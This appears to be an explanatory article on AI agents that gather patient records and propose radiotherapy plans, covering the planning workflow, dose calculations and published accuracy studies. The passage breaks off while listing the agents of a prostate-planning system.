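# AI agents that propose radiotherapy plans, and the oversight they need

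## How a radiotherapy plan is made, and what an AI agent is

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often beams of high-energy photons that a linear accelerator aims at the tumour from several directions. Zhu, Chua and colleagues estimate that about 10 million people needed it in 2022, half of everyone newly diagnosed with cancer (*Global radiotherapy demands and corresponding radiotherapy-professional workforce requirements*). Every beam that reaches a tumour also passes through healthy tissue. A radiotherapy plan specifies how much dose each part of the body will receive and how the machine will deliver it.

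Several professions share the work of making a plan, and some research groups now propose giving part of it to AI agents. An agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained to predict and generate text, calls other programs and uses their results to choose each next step. Hospitals already use simpler AI tools, mainly to outline organs on scans. Researchers have so far tested planning agents mostly on past patients' cases.

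### From the decision to irradiate to the first fraction

When a patient has a tumour in the throat, a radiation oncologist, a physician who specialises in radiation treatment, examines the patient and reads the medical record, laboratory results and radiology report before deciding whether radiotherapy is suitable. *Learning the Treatment Process in Radiotherapy Using an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Chatbot*, which describes a teaching tool, counts this as the first of seven stages.

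If radiotherapy is suitable, the oncologist writes an order for simulation. At the simulation, radiation therapists choose the position the patient must be in for every treatment and take a planning CT scan. The scan shows the anatomy and provides the tissue properties needed to calculate the dose. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's minimum practice standards. Its typical order lists the patient's position, the device that holds the patient still, the type of scan, and any earlier radiation treatment or implanted device. The therapists check the patient's identity, consent and the side of the body to be treated.

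The prescription is the physician's order for the total dose, the number of fractions and the target. A fraction is one treatment session, or the part of the total dose given in it. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. This patient's prescription might read 70 Gy in 35 fractions, or 2 Gy a session. Xia and colleagues want the oncologist to draft the prescription before planning starts, ideally before the scan, and to finalise it once the plan exists. Departments differ on when this happens. *Longitudinal evaluation of workflow optimization in radiotherapy* timed a workflow in which staff submit the prescription after the scan.

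The next step is contouring, which means outlining the tumour and the organs on the planning scan. The oncologist outlines the visible tumour and the area of suspected spread. Adding a margin around that area for movement and set-up error gives the planning target volume (PTV), the region to be treated. Organs at risk (OARs) are healthy organs near the target whose dose must be limited. In this patient they include the spinal cord and the parotid glands, which make saliva. The oncologist may give the planner written instructions for adding the margin and outlining the organs, but must review and approve every contour.

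Software already does much of this drawing for patients under treatment. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, 81% of UK cancer centres used AI to outline tumours or organs, and 76% of users said it reduced their workload. An oncologist must still check the outlines.

The planner, usually a dosimetrist (a specialist in dose calculation) or a medical physicist, now works in the treatment planning system (TPS), the hospital software that calculates and optimises the dose. Two common techniques are intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), which shapes the dose from fixed beam angles, and volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), which shapes it while the machine rotates around the patient. For both, the planner enters optimisation objectives, each a weighted dose goal for one structure, and the TPS searches for machine settings that come close to meeting them.

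Planning then proceeds in two loops, according to *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*. In one, the planner inspects the result, changes the objectives and runs the TPS again. In the other, the oncologist and the physicist review the plan and return it with comments. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (Maniscalco, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single optimisation takes 5 to 30 minutes and the whole exchange typically takes 3 to 7 days. If the planner cannot meet every goal, Xia and colleagues expect the planner and the oncologist to agree on a compromise and record it.

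A plan then needs sign-off, which is formal approval by a named, qualified person. In the department that *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* describes, the oncologist approves the prescription and the plan, a physicist checks and signs the plan, and the software blocks treatment if any of these approvals is missing. Physicists also carry out patient-specific quality assurance, a measurement or recalculation that tests whether the machine will deliver the planned dose. At the first fraction, the radiation therapists put the patient back into the simulation position, confirm the position with images if the prescription requires them, and start the beam.

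### Reading a dose limit

A plan has doses at hundreds of thousands of points, too many to read individually, so clinicians use the dose-volume histogram (DVH). This curve shows, for each dose, what share of a structure receives at least that much. Suppose the TPS divides one parotid gland into ten equal blocks, or voxels, and calculates doses of 5, 8, 10, 14, 18, 22, 28, 35, 42 and 58 Gy. A real gland has far more voxels, but the DVH is calculated the same way.

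| Dose level | Share of the gland receiving at least this dose |
|---|---|
| 0 Gy | 100% |
| 10 Gy | 80% |
| 20 Gy | 50% |
| 30 Gy | 30% |
| 40 Gy | 20% |
| 50 Gy | 10% |
| 60 Gy | 0% |

A typical limit for this organ is "parotid mean dose < 26 Gy", which means the dose averaged over the whole gland must stay below 26 gray. The ten doses average 24 Gy, so the plan meets this limit even though a tenth of the gland receives 58 Gy. If the dose to that hottest voxel rose to 70 Gy, the mean would be 25.2 Gy and the plan would still meet the limit.

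A limit for the target can instead set a minimum dose. "PTV V70Gy ≥ 95%" means that at least 95% of the planning target volume must receive 70 gray or more, here the full prescribed dose. It doesn't restrict how far the remaining 5% may fall short, so planners set several limits on one structure. In Siemens Healthineers' *IMRT SX1*, a competition plan for a pancreatic tumour with 52 Gy in 26 fractions, the goals were 52 Gy in at least 95% of the target, 49.4 Gy in at least 99%, and no more than 53 Gy in the hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres. The plan met the first goal, at 95.3%, but missed the last, at 53.9 Gy, which was still within the permitted variation of up to 56 Gy. Other teams set different limits. For brain tumours, *Non-coplanar VMAT plans for postoperative primary brain tumour* required the full 54 Gy in at least 98% of the target.

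A DVH does not show where in an organ each dose falls. The parotid curve would be the same if the ten doses were rearranged among the ten voxels, for example with the 58 Gy in the middle of the gland instead of at the edge next to the tumour. So clinicians also look at the dose slice by slice on the scan.

### Comparing schedules with different fractions

Tissue reacts to the size of each fraction as well as to the total. To compare schedules, oncologists convert each one into EQD2, the dose in 2 Gy fractions that would have the same biological effect. The conversion rests on the linear-quadratic model of cell killing. In that model, a total dose D in fractions of size d has the effect D(α + βd), where α stands for damage in proportion to dose and β for damage that grows with its square. Setting this equal to the effect of 2 Gy fractions, EQD2 × (α + 2β), and dividing by β gives

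$$\mathrm{EQD2} = D\,\frac{d + \alpha/\beta}{2 + \alpha/\beta}$$

The ratio α/β, in gray, describes the tissue. The lower it is, the more a larger fraction raises the effect. Take α/β = 3 Gy and two schedules:

- 60 Gy in 20 fractions has d = 3 Gy, so EQD2 = 60 × 6/5 = 72 Gy.
- 78 Gy in 39 fractions has d = 2 Gy, so EQD2 = 78 × 5/5 = 78 Gy.

The totals differ by 18 Gy and the effects by 6 Gy. With α/β = 10 Gy, the first schedule comes to 65 Gy and the gap widens to 13 Gy. With 1.5 Gy, it comes to 77.1 Gy and the gap narrows to 0.9 Gy. So comparing two prescriptions depends heavily on α/β, which clinicians take from published estimates and do not measure in the patient. A planner also cannot apply an organ limit set for 39 fractions to a 20-fraction plan without adjusting it.

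### What the optimiser solves

Inside the TPS, planning becomes a problem in linear algebra. The software divides each beam into narrow beamlets and the body into voxels, and links them by

$$d = Ax$$

Here x is the list of beamlet intensities, none of which can be negative, and d is now the list of doses in all the voxels. Entry (i, j) of the dose-influence matrix A is the dose that beamlet j adds to voxel i at unit intensity. This form fits IMRT directly. In VMAT the TPS may instead optimise the dose rate and the positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam, and these determine the intensities.

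To choose x, the TPS minimises a weighted sum of squared violations:

$$F(x) = \sum_{k} w_k \sum_{i \in S_k} v_k(d_i)^2$$

Each objective k applies to the voxels of one structure, S_k, and has a weight w_k that the planner sets. The violation v_k is how far, in gray, a voxel's dose falls below the minimum in a target or exceeds the maximum in an organ. A voxel that meets its goal adds nothing. Because the violations are squared, one miss of 10 Gy counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 Gy.

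A miniature case shows how the structures compete. Let the tumour, the parotid and the spinal cord be one voxel each, with two beamlets. Both give the tumour 1 Gy per unit of intensity. The first also gives the parotid 0.5 Gy, and the second gives the cord 0.5 Gy. The goals are at least 60 Gy to the tumour and at most 6 Gy to each organ, which the two beamlets cannot achieve together. The tumour and cord weights stay at 1. Minimising F gives:

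| Parotid weight | Beamlet 1 | Beamlet 2 | Tumour | Parotid | Cord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 56 Gy | 14 Gy | 14 Gy |
| 4 | 18 | 36 | 54 Gy | 9 Gy | 18 Gy |

Quadrupling the parotid's weight lowers its dose by 5 Gy. The optimiser does this by moving intensity to the second beamlet, which raises the cord's dose by 4 Gy and lowers the tumour's by 2 Gy. Both solutions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither can be improved for one structure without making it worse for another. Mathematics alone can't determine which is better, because that depends on a judgement about whether saliva or the safety of the cord matters more for this patient.

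The weights have no clinical meaning. A planner cannot tell in advance that a weight of 4 will change a dose by 5 Gy, and the same weight would have a different effect in another patient, with another matrix A. So planners change a weight, run the optimisation, look at the DVH and try again.

### The pressure to automate

Planners who work by trial and error produce different plans for the same patient. In *Variation in external beam treatment plan quality*, Nelms, Robinson and colleagues (2012) compared 125 plans from around the world for one prostate case. To leave nothing to interpretation, they gave planners the exact rules of a 14-part score. According to Maniscalco and colleagues' summary, quality varied widely, and neither the planning system nor the planner's experience, certification or confidence explained the variation. In *Interobserver variability in radiation therapy plan output*,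 Berry, Boczkowski and colleagues had 40 planners on five campuses of one institution plan treatment for the same patient with an oesophageal tumour. The scores ranged from 80.24 to 135.89.

Experience may matter more in routine work. *Replacing manual planning with automatic iterative planning*, a rectal cancer study, did find that less experienced planners produced weaker plans. The results may differ because planners in the prostate study were given the scoring rules, whereas in a clinic, experience helps planners know what the physician will accept.

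Physicians and physicists often disagree about how good a plan is. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, five oncologists and four physicists from one department scored 65 plans from 1 to 7. The median pair of judges gave the same score to 27.7% of the plans and agreed on whether a plan was acceptable for 78.5%. Two judges scored the plans again and repeated their own scores on only 52.3% and 40.0% of them. Automation can make plans more uniform, but these results leave it unclear whose standard those plans should meet. They also complicate any study that uses the human-made clinical plan as the reference.

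Another motive is to reduce delay. Maniscalco and colleagues cite estimates that each month of waiting lowers local control of head and neck cancer by about 8%, and by about 20% for the fastest-growing tumours. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 40% of patients waiting for radiotherapy in England in 2025 began within 62 days of referral, against a general target of 85%. Planning accounts for only some of those days. At Maniscalco and colleagues' hospital, the median time from approval of the contours to completion of the planner's task was 53.4 hours. Five 30-minute optimisations would take up two and a half of those hours. Much of the rest is probably queueing, other work and waiting for replies. An agent that runs overnight could save some of that time, but it would not shorten the wait for a scan, a physician's decision or a place on the machine.

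Staff figures need similar care, because most of them do not count planners. The Royal College's census found the UK 17% short of consultant clinical oncologists in 2025, equal to 234 full-time posts, and forecast a 26% shortfall by 2030. These doctors prescribe treatment and approve plans, so an optimisation agent would save them little work. The census is vaguer about planning staff. It found that 15% of heads of service said they had enough other staff, a group that includes nurses and radiographers as well as medical physicists. One head of service traced a ten-week wait for radiotherapy to a recruitment freeze and the removal of a quarter of radiography and physics posts.

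Zhu and colleagues calculate that patients worldwide needed 28,395 medical physicists and 51,111 radiation oncologists in 2022 and will need about two-thirds more in 2050 (47,026 and 84,646). They used fixed ratios, such as one physicist for every 450 patients. The figures describe need and do not show how many people work in these jobs.

### Automation before language models

Efforts to shorten the trial and error began long before language models. Knowledge-based planning, used in commercial products such as RapidPlan, fits a statistical model to a hospital's earlier plans and predicts from a new patient's anatomy which DVH curves are achievable, so the planner can enter a realistic goal. Multi-criteria optimisation calculates a family of Pareto-optimal plans and lets the planner move between them, though a person must still prepare the initial plan and choose the final one.

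Dose prediction uses a neural network, trained on past plans, to estimate the whole three-dimensional dose from the scan and contours. In one rectal cancer scheme that Maniscalco and colleagues cite, starting the optimiser from such predictions cut manual planning time by nearly half. The prediction doesn't include machine settings, so the TPS must still find ones that produce a similar dose. Most networks also work for only one disease site and one prescription each.

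Reinforcement learning comes closest to imitating the planner. A network takes in the plan's current dose figures, changes an optimisation parameter and receives a reward if the plan improves. Over many trials, it learns a policy for adjusting the parameters. The reward is hard to write because a single number has to represent a physician's whole judgement. It is also hard to understand why the trained network makes one change rather than another.

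Much of this account of shortcomings comes from Maniscalco and colleagues, who were presenting their own agent system and stress the gaps it aims to fill. Still, in their survey, each method covers part of the work, and a person joins the parts.

### What makes a program an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes the core of an agent when a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, carries out the requests it writes in an agreed format, and returns the results as new text. The agent then works in a loop, observing the current state, choosing a step, calling a tool, and observing what changed.

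In the miniature case above, the agent would first receive the doses from the TPS: tumour 56 Gy, parotid 14 Gy, cord 14 Gy. The model might raise the parotid's weight from 1 to 4. The surrounding program passes the new weight to the TPS, which solves for x again and returns doses of 54, 9 and 18 Gy. Given the higher cord dose, the model might then raise the cord's weight, restore the parotid's old weight or stop. The loop ends when the plan meets its goals or after a preset number of rounds.

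The TPS calculates every dose in this exchange. The language model takes over the planner's job in the first loop, which is to choose the objectives and weights. Several groups have tested this on brain, lung, prostate, cervix, and head and neck cases.

Reinforcement learning also repeats a cycle of observing and acting, but it chooses actions differently. A reinforcement-learning network uses a reward to pick from adjustments that its designers built in. A language model can work from a physician's written wishes, including vague ones. Maniscalco and colleagues give the example of an instruction to prioritize preventing dry mouth. A language model can also move between tools and write out its reasons, which a clinician can read and challenge. However, those written reasons are also text generated by the model, and they may not match what actually produced the choice.

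By this definition, the contouring software in UK hospitals is not an agent, because it only takes in a scan and returns outlines. An agent does not have to control a TPS, however. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes RadOnc-GPT, which calls functions to fetch data from a hospital's electronic records, assembles the evidence and returns a structured summary in roughly 10 to 30 seconds per patient.

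## How agents read scans, lab results and medical records

Radiation oncologists use scans, lab results and medical records to decide on treatment, and hospitals often keep these in separate computer systems. Staff who gather this information by hand for a meeting can overlook some of it, duplicate it or miss the latest version, according to *The Use of an Integrated Digital Tool to Improve the Efficiency*, which describes a trial in Taiwan. RadOnc-GPT and similar agents gather the information instead, and some also recommend a treatment.

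### What each source adds

Diagnostic scans such as CT, MRI and PET show how large the tumour is, whether it has grown into neighbouring organs and whether it has spread. The cancer's stage depends largely on these findings and often determines whether treatment aims to cure the disease or relieve symptoms. Scans also show how close the tumour lies to the spinal cord, the bowel or other organs at risk.

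Blood tests add information that scans can't. Oncologists measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate tissue releases into the blood, to judge how dangerous a prostate cancer is before treatment and to watch for its return afterwards. Low white-cell or platelet counts may delay treatment, especially if the beams will cross a lot of bone marrow or the patient is also having chemotherapy. Kidney function affects whether a patient can safely receive cisplatin, a drug that oncologists often combine with head and neck radiotherapy. If the target is in the liver or near a kidney, blood tests indicate how much function that organ can safely lose. Some of these values change within days, so each result needs to be read with its date.

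The medical record holds most of the other information an agent needs. The pathology report identifies the type of cancer and how aggressive it looks under the microscope. Other entries cover earlier radiotherapy, current drugs, a possible pregnancy, and implants such as pacemakers, which radiation can damage. The record should also include the patient's wishes. Someone who lives three hours from the hospital may prefer a shorter course, for example, but staff usually record such preferences in free text, if at all.

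A single entry in a medical record can change a treatment decision. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded meeting of a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss a patient's case and agree on treatment. Early on, someone proposed a second round of radiation to the prostate bed, where the gland had been. The radiation oncologist then pointed out that the patient had already received 71.8 Gy. The board dropped the proposal and chose to monitor him instead, guided by how fast his PSA doubled.

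### What the vendors propose

Amazon Web Services (AWS), GE HealthCare and Microsoft each propose dividing this reading among specialist agents. Each agent handles one kind of source or task, and a coordinating agent combines their findings.

GE Healthcare's *How agentic AI systems can solve the three most pressing problems* describes an invented patient with progressive prostate cancer. When a new PSA value, MRI or biopsy report enters his record, a coordinating agent starts whichever it needs of five specialist agents, which cover clinical notes, genetic tests, blood chemistry, scans and biopsies. The notes agent has to separate current problems from old ones, and the biopsy agent grades the tumour. The coordinator then passes the combined assessment to a program that writes treatment suggestions, files them in the record and notifies the oncologist. Another agent checks the model of a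 patient's pacemaker before an MRI.

A second document, GE HealthCare's *Agents of change*, calls the coordinator a "virtual attending", after the senior physician who leads a hospital team. The system would score each piece of data by its age and the credibility of its source, and keep a record tracing every conclusion back to its origin.

AWS's *Accelerate breast cancer treatment planning with agentic AI* describes three specialist agents working under a coordinator. One gathers the current scans and clinical data, another searches the patient's history for conditions that affect treatment, such as high blood pressure, and the third looks up guidelines, trials and new research. The oncologist reviews and edits the result before approving it.

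Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* lists more roles, including an agent that arranges the patient's history by date and another that works out the cancer's stage. Specialists can question the agents in a shared chat, and other companies can add their own agents.

These documents describe what the companies want to build, but none reports how often the complete system gets a patient's facts or treatment right. GE HealthCare says its design is a concept that no regulator has cleared and that may never become a product. Microsoft offers its software for research and development and warns against using it as it stands for diagnosis or treatment. The closest example to clinical use in these documents is at Stanford, whose chief information officer says clinicians already use summaries from a GPT model in tumour board meetings. Stanford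 was still exploring the multi-agent version.

The phrase "treatment plan" can also mislead, because AWS's system produces a written therapy recommendation and does not calculate dose. GE HealthCare mentions custom dose plans for radiotherapy only as possible future additions.

It is unclear whether several agents read a record better than one. With several, each specialist agent has a narrower task and less text to process, and a separate agent can look for contradictions. But the coordinating agent may see only the specialists' summaries, so a detail that one of them leaves out is hard to recover. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, suggest using a single model for simple tasks and several agents for complex ones. According to *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), researchers know little about whether multi-agent designs improve recommendations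 in cancer care. The paper describes one such system, EvoMDT, which has five agents and a knowledge base. After each task, EvoMDT rewrites its own instructions using its own feedback on the result. This could help it learn, but it could also entrench a mistake that the system doesn't recognise.

The best support for the multi-agent design comes from *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on brain tumour cases. Agents for radiology, pathology, genetics, guidelines and therapy write each claim and its evidence into a shared ledger. A critic agent looks for contradictions, and a safety governor then releases the recommendation, qualifies it, or defers it if the evidence is too thin or out of date. When the team disabled the ledger, the critic and the governor, the system failed in the ways they had predicted. They also kept the amount of text processed equal in their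 comparison, so the advantage they measured did not come from extra computation.

### Retrieving a fact, step by step

RadOnc-GPT shows how a working agent does this. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, connected it to the Mayo Clinic's electronic health records and its radiotherapy database. (*RadOnc-GPT* (2023), an earlier work on a language model of the same name, covered diagnosis codes and the choice of radiation type, and should not be confused with the agent.)

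The agent first needs the right patient and the right documents. An outside program supplies the patient's identification number and the question, so the model never has to pick a patient by name. The model then chooses from a fixed list of functions, each of which fetches one kind of data, such as diagnoses, past treatments or pathology reports. Clinical notes have a date, a signature and a specialty, so for a prostate patient the agent can request every note from urology and radiation oncology. Many other systems instead search for passages whose wording resembles the question, a method that can separate a finding from its context.

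Next, the agent must extract the exact value and its unit. For example, a creatinine level of 1.1 milligrams per decilitre, a common measure of kidney function that is normal for many adults at this level, is about 97 in micromoles per litre. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Clinical Oncology*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that such inconsistent formats are a general obstacle to combining cancer data. Language models also make copying errors. Early in testing, RadOnc-GPT sometimes cut off part of treatment course identifiers that began with numbers, and Holmes and colleagues found the fault only because they compared the output with the database.

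A separate program should do any arithmetic a question requires. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave agents calculators built for specific clinical formulas. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents.

The sources an agent reads may disagree. A newer result usually outranks an older one, and the laboratory's own entry outranks a copy in a letter. Sometimes neither source deserves automatic preference, and the agent should report the conflict rather than silently choose one. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave an agent cases in which the mutation in the patient's description did not match the result of an image-analysis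 tool. The agent reported the mismatch, recommended another genetic test and set out treatment options for each possible result.

The agent should also cite the source of each statement so that a clinician can check it. In the same study, experts reviewed 257 citations and judged that 194 supported the agent's statement, 59 were irrelevant and 4 contradicted it. The citations were mostly to medical literature and guidelines. A citation to a patient's record is easier to check because it can point to one dated entry.

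Finally, the agent has to report what it could not find. When a RadOnc-GPT function finds nothing, it returns an explicit message that no data exist for that patient and request. Without this message, a model might treat a missing pacemaker entry as proof that the patient has no pacemaker.

That message does not cover text the system finds and later discards. In rare cases, the retrieved material is too long for the model, and a program cuts 250 words at a time from the end of the oldest messages in the conversation. Each function lists the newest entries first, so the oldest entries are removed. This makes sense for most questions, but a letter about radiotherapy at another hospital fifteen years ago would be among the first things removed. Radiotherapy courses at the Mayo Clinic are partly protected because the agent can also fetch them from the treatment database.

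### An example with an outdated PSA

Suppose a man had curative radiotherapy for prostate cancer in 2021, and in September 2026 his oncologist asks an agent whether the cancer has returned. One of the criteria Holmes and colleagues used for recurrence is a PSA of 2 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) above the nadir, the lowest value since treatment. The invented record contains these entries:

| Date | Source | Entry |
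|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2023 | Laboratory | PSA 0.4 ng/mL |
| 10 June 2025 | Laboratory | PSA 1.1 ng/mL |
| 12 January 2026 | Laboratory | PSA 1.9 ng/mL |
| 12 March 2026 | Clinic letter | "PSA 1.9, no sign of recurrence" |
| 12 August 2026 | Laboratory | PSA 2.6 ng/mL |

The nadir is 0.4, so the threshold is 2.4 ng/mL. The August result exceeds it, and the patient meets the criterion.

An agent that reads only the clinic notes would reach the opposite answer. The letter was correct in March, and it is easy to rely on because it answers the oncologist's question directly. This could happen in practice, because the example functions that Holmes and colleagues list for RadOnc-GPT fetch notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, but none is specifically for laboratory results. Some PSA values may therefore have reached the model through notes.

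Losing the oldest entry, the 2023 result, causes a different error. The lowest remaining value is then 1.1, so the threshold rises to 3.1. The agent finds the correct current PSA and applies the correct rule, but wrongly concludes that there is no recurrence.

Dates matter again if the oncologist asks how fast the PSA is rising. For values P₁ and P₂ measured t months apart, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{t\,\ln 2}{\ln(P_2/P_1)}$$

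From 12 January to 12 August the PSA rose from 1.9 to 2.6 in seven months, which gives a doubling time of 15.5 months. If the agent takes the letter's date for the date of the blood sample, the interval shrinks to five months and the doubling time to 11 months. The cancer would look more aggressive than it is. (Clinicians normally use three or more values, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't protect it against wrong dates.)

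A useful answer would give the August PSA value and the nadir, each with its unit, sample date and source, and note that the letter predates the latest test. It should also state that the record has no recent scan and no entry on hormone treatment, which lowers PSA. A high PSA suggests that the cancer has returned but doesn't show where, so the oncologist would still need images before considering more radiotherapy.

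### Accuracy on looking up and interpreting records

Holmes and colleagues tested RadOnc-GPT on the records of 895 past patients. For 500 of these patients, the agent only had to copy structured data. It reproduced all 3,000 demographic entries and listed the radiotherapy courses correctly for 497 patients (99.4%). The required output for each course included its identifier, diagnosis codes, plan identifiers and type of radiation, but not the dose or the number of fractions. The result therefore shows that the agent can find earlier courses in the hospital's own database, but not that it can report how much radiation they delivered.

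The team used the other 395 patients to test the agent's interpretation. The agent combined notes, reports and structured data to decide whether a cancer had come back or whether radiation had caused osteoradionecrosis (death of bone tissue) in the jaw. The team compared the agent's answers with labels from earlier physician or staff review, and an oncologist examined each disagreement.

| Question | Patients | Accuracy before review of disagreements | Accuracy after | True cases missed after |
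|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoradionecrosis of the jaw | 233 | 84.5% | 95.2% | 0 of 48 |
| Prostate cancer recurrence | 80 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3 of 40 |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 82 | 92.7% | 96.3% | 1 of 47 |

Most of the improvement came from mistakes in the original labels. Of 48 disagreements, Holmes and colleagues attributed 30 to errors in the labels and 13 to errors by the agent, and left 5 undecided. Two of the label errors were small lymph node recurrences that people had missed when reading the charts. An agent could therefore help audit a registry even if it is not allowed to advise on treatment.

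The accuracy figures after review are probably somewhat too high. The oncologists looked only at cases where the agent and the original label disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake the two shared. A single oncologist judged each group of patients, and the final figures leave out the undecided cases. The text reports 13 errors, but the final results contain 18 (14 false alarms and 4 missed cases), and the published accuracies match the higher count. False alarms were most common for jaw damage, where 11 of the agent's 59 positive answers were wrong.

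Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that an agent can find and interpret facts in real radiotherapy records at one hospital. But the evidence concerns events after treatment, and the agent read radiology reports without examining the scans.

### Accuracy on recommending treatment

Ferber and colleagues' 2025 study comes closer to a treatment decision and includes images. Their agent used GPT-4 with tools for outlining tumours, predicting mutations from microscope slides and searching the literature. The team wrote 20 realistic cases of digestive-tract cancer, and four experts judged the answers without knowing their source.

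The agent successfully made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. It supplied 87.2% of the points that experts expected in a good answer, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without tools or retrieved documents. Of the agent's 245 statements, 223 (91.0%) were correct, 16 were wrong and 6 were potentially harmful. The paper's abstract says the agent reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but that figure is the share of statements that were correct. With six potentially harmful statements across 20 patients, a clinician would have to check every answer.

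The study's conditions were also easier than a hospital's. Each patient's history fitted on about a page, while a real record may run to hundreds of documents, and the image tools analysed single slices of a scan instead of the full volume. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* concludes that the study shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness, which seems right.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, used real records and far more laboratory data. It tested an agent called MIRA on more than 500 past emergency cases in a simulated record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, read the results and proposed treatment. On 311 cases it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. Those conditions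 may have favoured the software, since physicians do not normally take a history by typing to a program. Only 21 of the 311 patients had cancer, all pancreatic, and MIRA did no better than the physicians on those cases. The result shows that an agent can use blood tests well in common emergencies, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can weigh a falling platelet count against the benefit of starting radiotherapy on time.

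Tumour board discussions are a harder test. Li and colleagues took 611 cases from recordings of real meetings on YouTube. In one task, a model had to answer a question the board had put to a specialist. The best of nine models scored 3.43 out of 5 for agreement with the specialist's actual answer. Across models, the rate of critical errors ranged from 5.6% to 43.5%, and the rate of unsupported claims from 10.0% to 74.5%. In the other task, a model had to simulate the whole meeting and reach a conclusion, and the best score for agreement with the board was 2.78.

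Another language model assigned these scores, and an answer that differs from the board's isn't always worse. But the models received a case summary and the presenters' slides, so people had already picked out the relevant results. A clinical agent would have to search the full record and could also make retrieval errors. Liu and colleagues' brain tumour system showed a similar gap between citing evidence and choosing the right action. It scored 0.914 out of 1 on whether the evidence supported its claims but only 0.772 on whether it recommended the right actions.

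Earlier studies of language models in breast cancer boards had similar findings. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* reports that these included harmful decisions, poor understanding of the order of treatments and difficulty taking past surgery into account. Radiotherapy decisions depend heavily on treatment order and past surgery.

Hardly any of this testing has taken place during patient care. In *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026) found 43 studies of healthcare agents up to December 2025. Most used simulations or laboratory tests, and few were clinical pilots or real deployments. Researchers rarely measured safety or patient outcomes.

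### The gap between the record and the dose plan

None of the systems above turns scans, laboratory results and records into a dose plan that a treatment machine could deliver. RadOnc-GPT returns labels, and the tumour-board agents recommend treatment in words. The main studies of planning agents start much later, with existing contours and a physician's prescription, and do not report using laboratory results. The dose and target are chosen after the treatment recommendation and before the planning agents start.

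A fact from the record can affect the dose only if someone turns it into a contour, a dose limit or a change to the prescription, so passing text from one kind of agent to the other would not be enough to connect them. For a pacemaker, someone would have to outline the device on the planning scan and set a maximum dose for it. A low platelet count has no direct equivalent in the planning system, but the oncologist might delay treatment or ask the planner to spare more bone marrow.

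Earlier radiotherapy is the hardest case. The 71.8 Gy in the tumour board's discussion was enough to stop a proposal, but a planner would also need the fraction size and the old dose distribution, neither of which a sentence in a clinic letter provides. If each fraction was 2.5 Gy, for example, the EQD2 would be 79 Gy (with α/β = 3 Gy). The dose distribution would show how much the rectum and bladder received, but the planner would have to align it with a new scan on which both organs have moved.

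At present the oncologist and the planner make these translations. A planning agent that receives only the contours and the prescription will optimise the dose without accounting for the earlier course, unless the oncologist or planner has already adjusted the limits.

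## How agents propose a dose prescription and a treatment target

Before a planning system can optimise a plan, an oncologist has to decide whether to irradiate, what dose to give in how many fractions, and which tissue to treat. A few research groups have used language models to propose the treatment or the dose, and more have built models that draw the target using information from the patient's record.

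### Why a dose calculation can't settle these decisions

A treatment planning system can calculate the dose that any arrangement of beams would deliver, but it can't determine whether the patient should have radiation. That depends on how the likely benefit compares with that of surgery, drugs or observation, and on which side effects the patient is willing to risk. Some men with slow-growing prostate cancer, for example, do well for years without treatment and would not benefit from radiation, however well planned.

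Choosing a dose and number of fractions means weighing tumour control against damage to healthy tissue. How 60 Gy in 20 fractions compares with 78 Gy in 39 depends on the assumed α/β, as the earlier example showed. The shorter course also spares the patient 19 hospital visits, but no formula converts that benefit into an equivalent chance of cure.

Oncologists build the target in layers. The gross tumour volume (GTV) is the tumour they can see or feel. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds tissue that may contain cancer cells in numbers too small to show on a scan, and the planning target volume (PTV) adds a safety margin. The edge of the CTV is often invisible, so the oncologist has to infer it from the type of cancer, its stage and any earlier surgery.

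*LLM-driven Multimodal Target Volume Contouring in Radiation Oncology* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules its South Korean team followed in choosing targets. For early breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, the target was the breast alone. If the cancer had reached the nodes or was locally advanced, the oncologists generally considered adding the nearby node regions. They treated the pelvic nodes in many men with high-risk prostate cancer, but not in those aged 80 or over. So two patients with nearly identical planning scans could need different targets. Omrani, Biswas and Jena (2026), in *Casting wider than U-Nets*, point out that stage influences the decision to treat, the dose and the choice of nodes, so one wrong entry for stage can lead to errors in all three.

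### A prescription from a "radiation oncologist" agent

Zhang, Jia and Qin, in *Orchestrated Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework for Automated Prostate Radiotherapy Planning*, presented a system that writes its own prescriptions to the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO). It has four language-model agents with the job titles of a planning team:

- The radiation oncologist agent reads structured diagnostic data, writes the prescription and ranks the organs at risk by priority.
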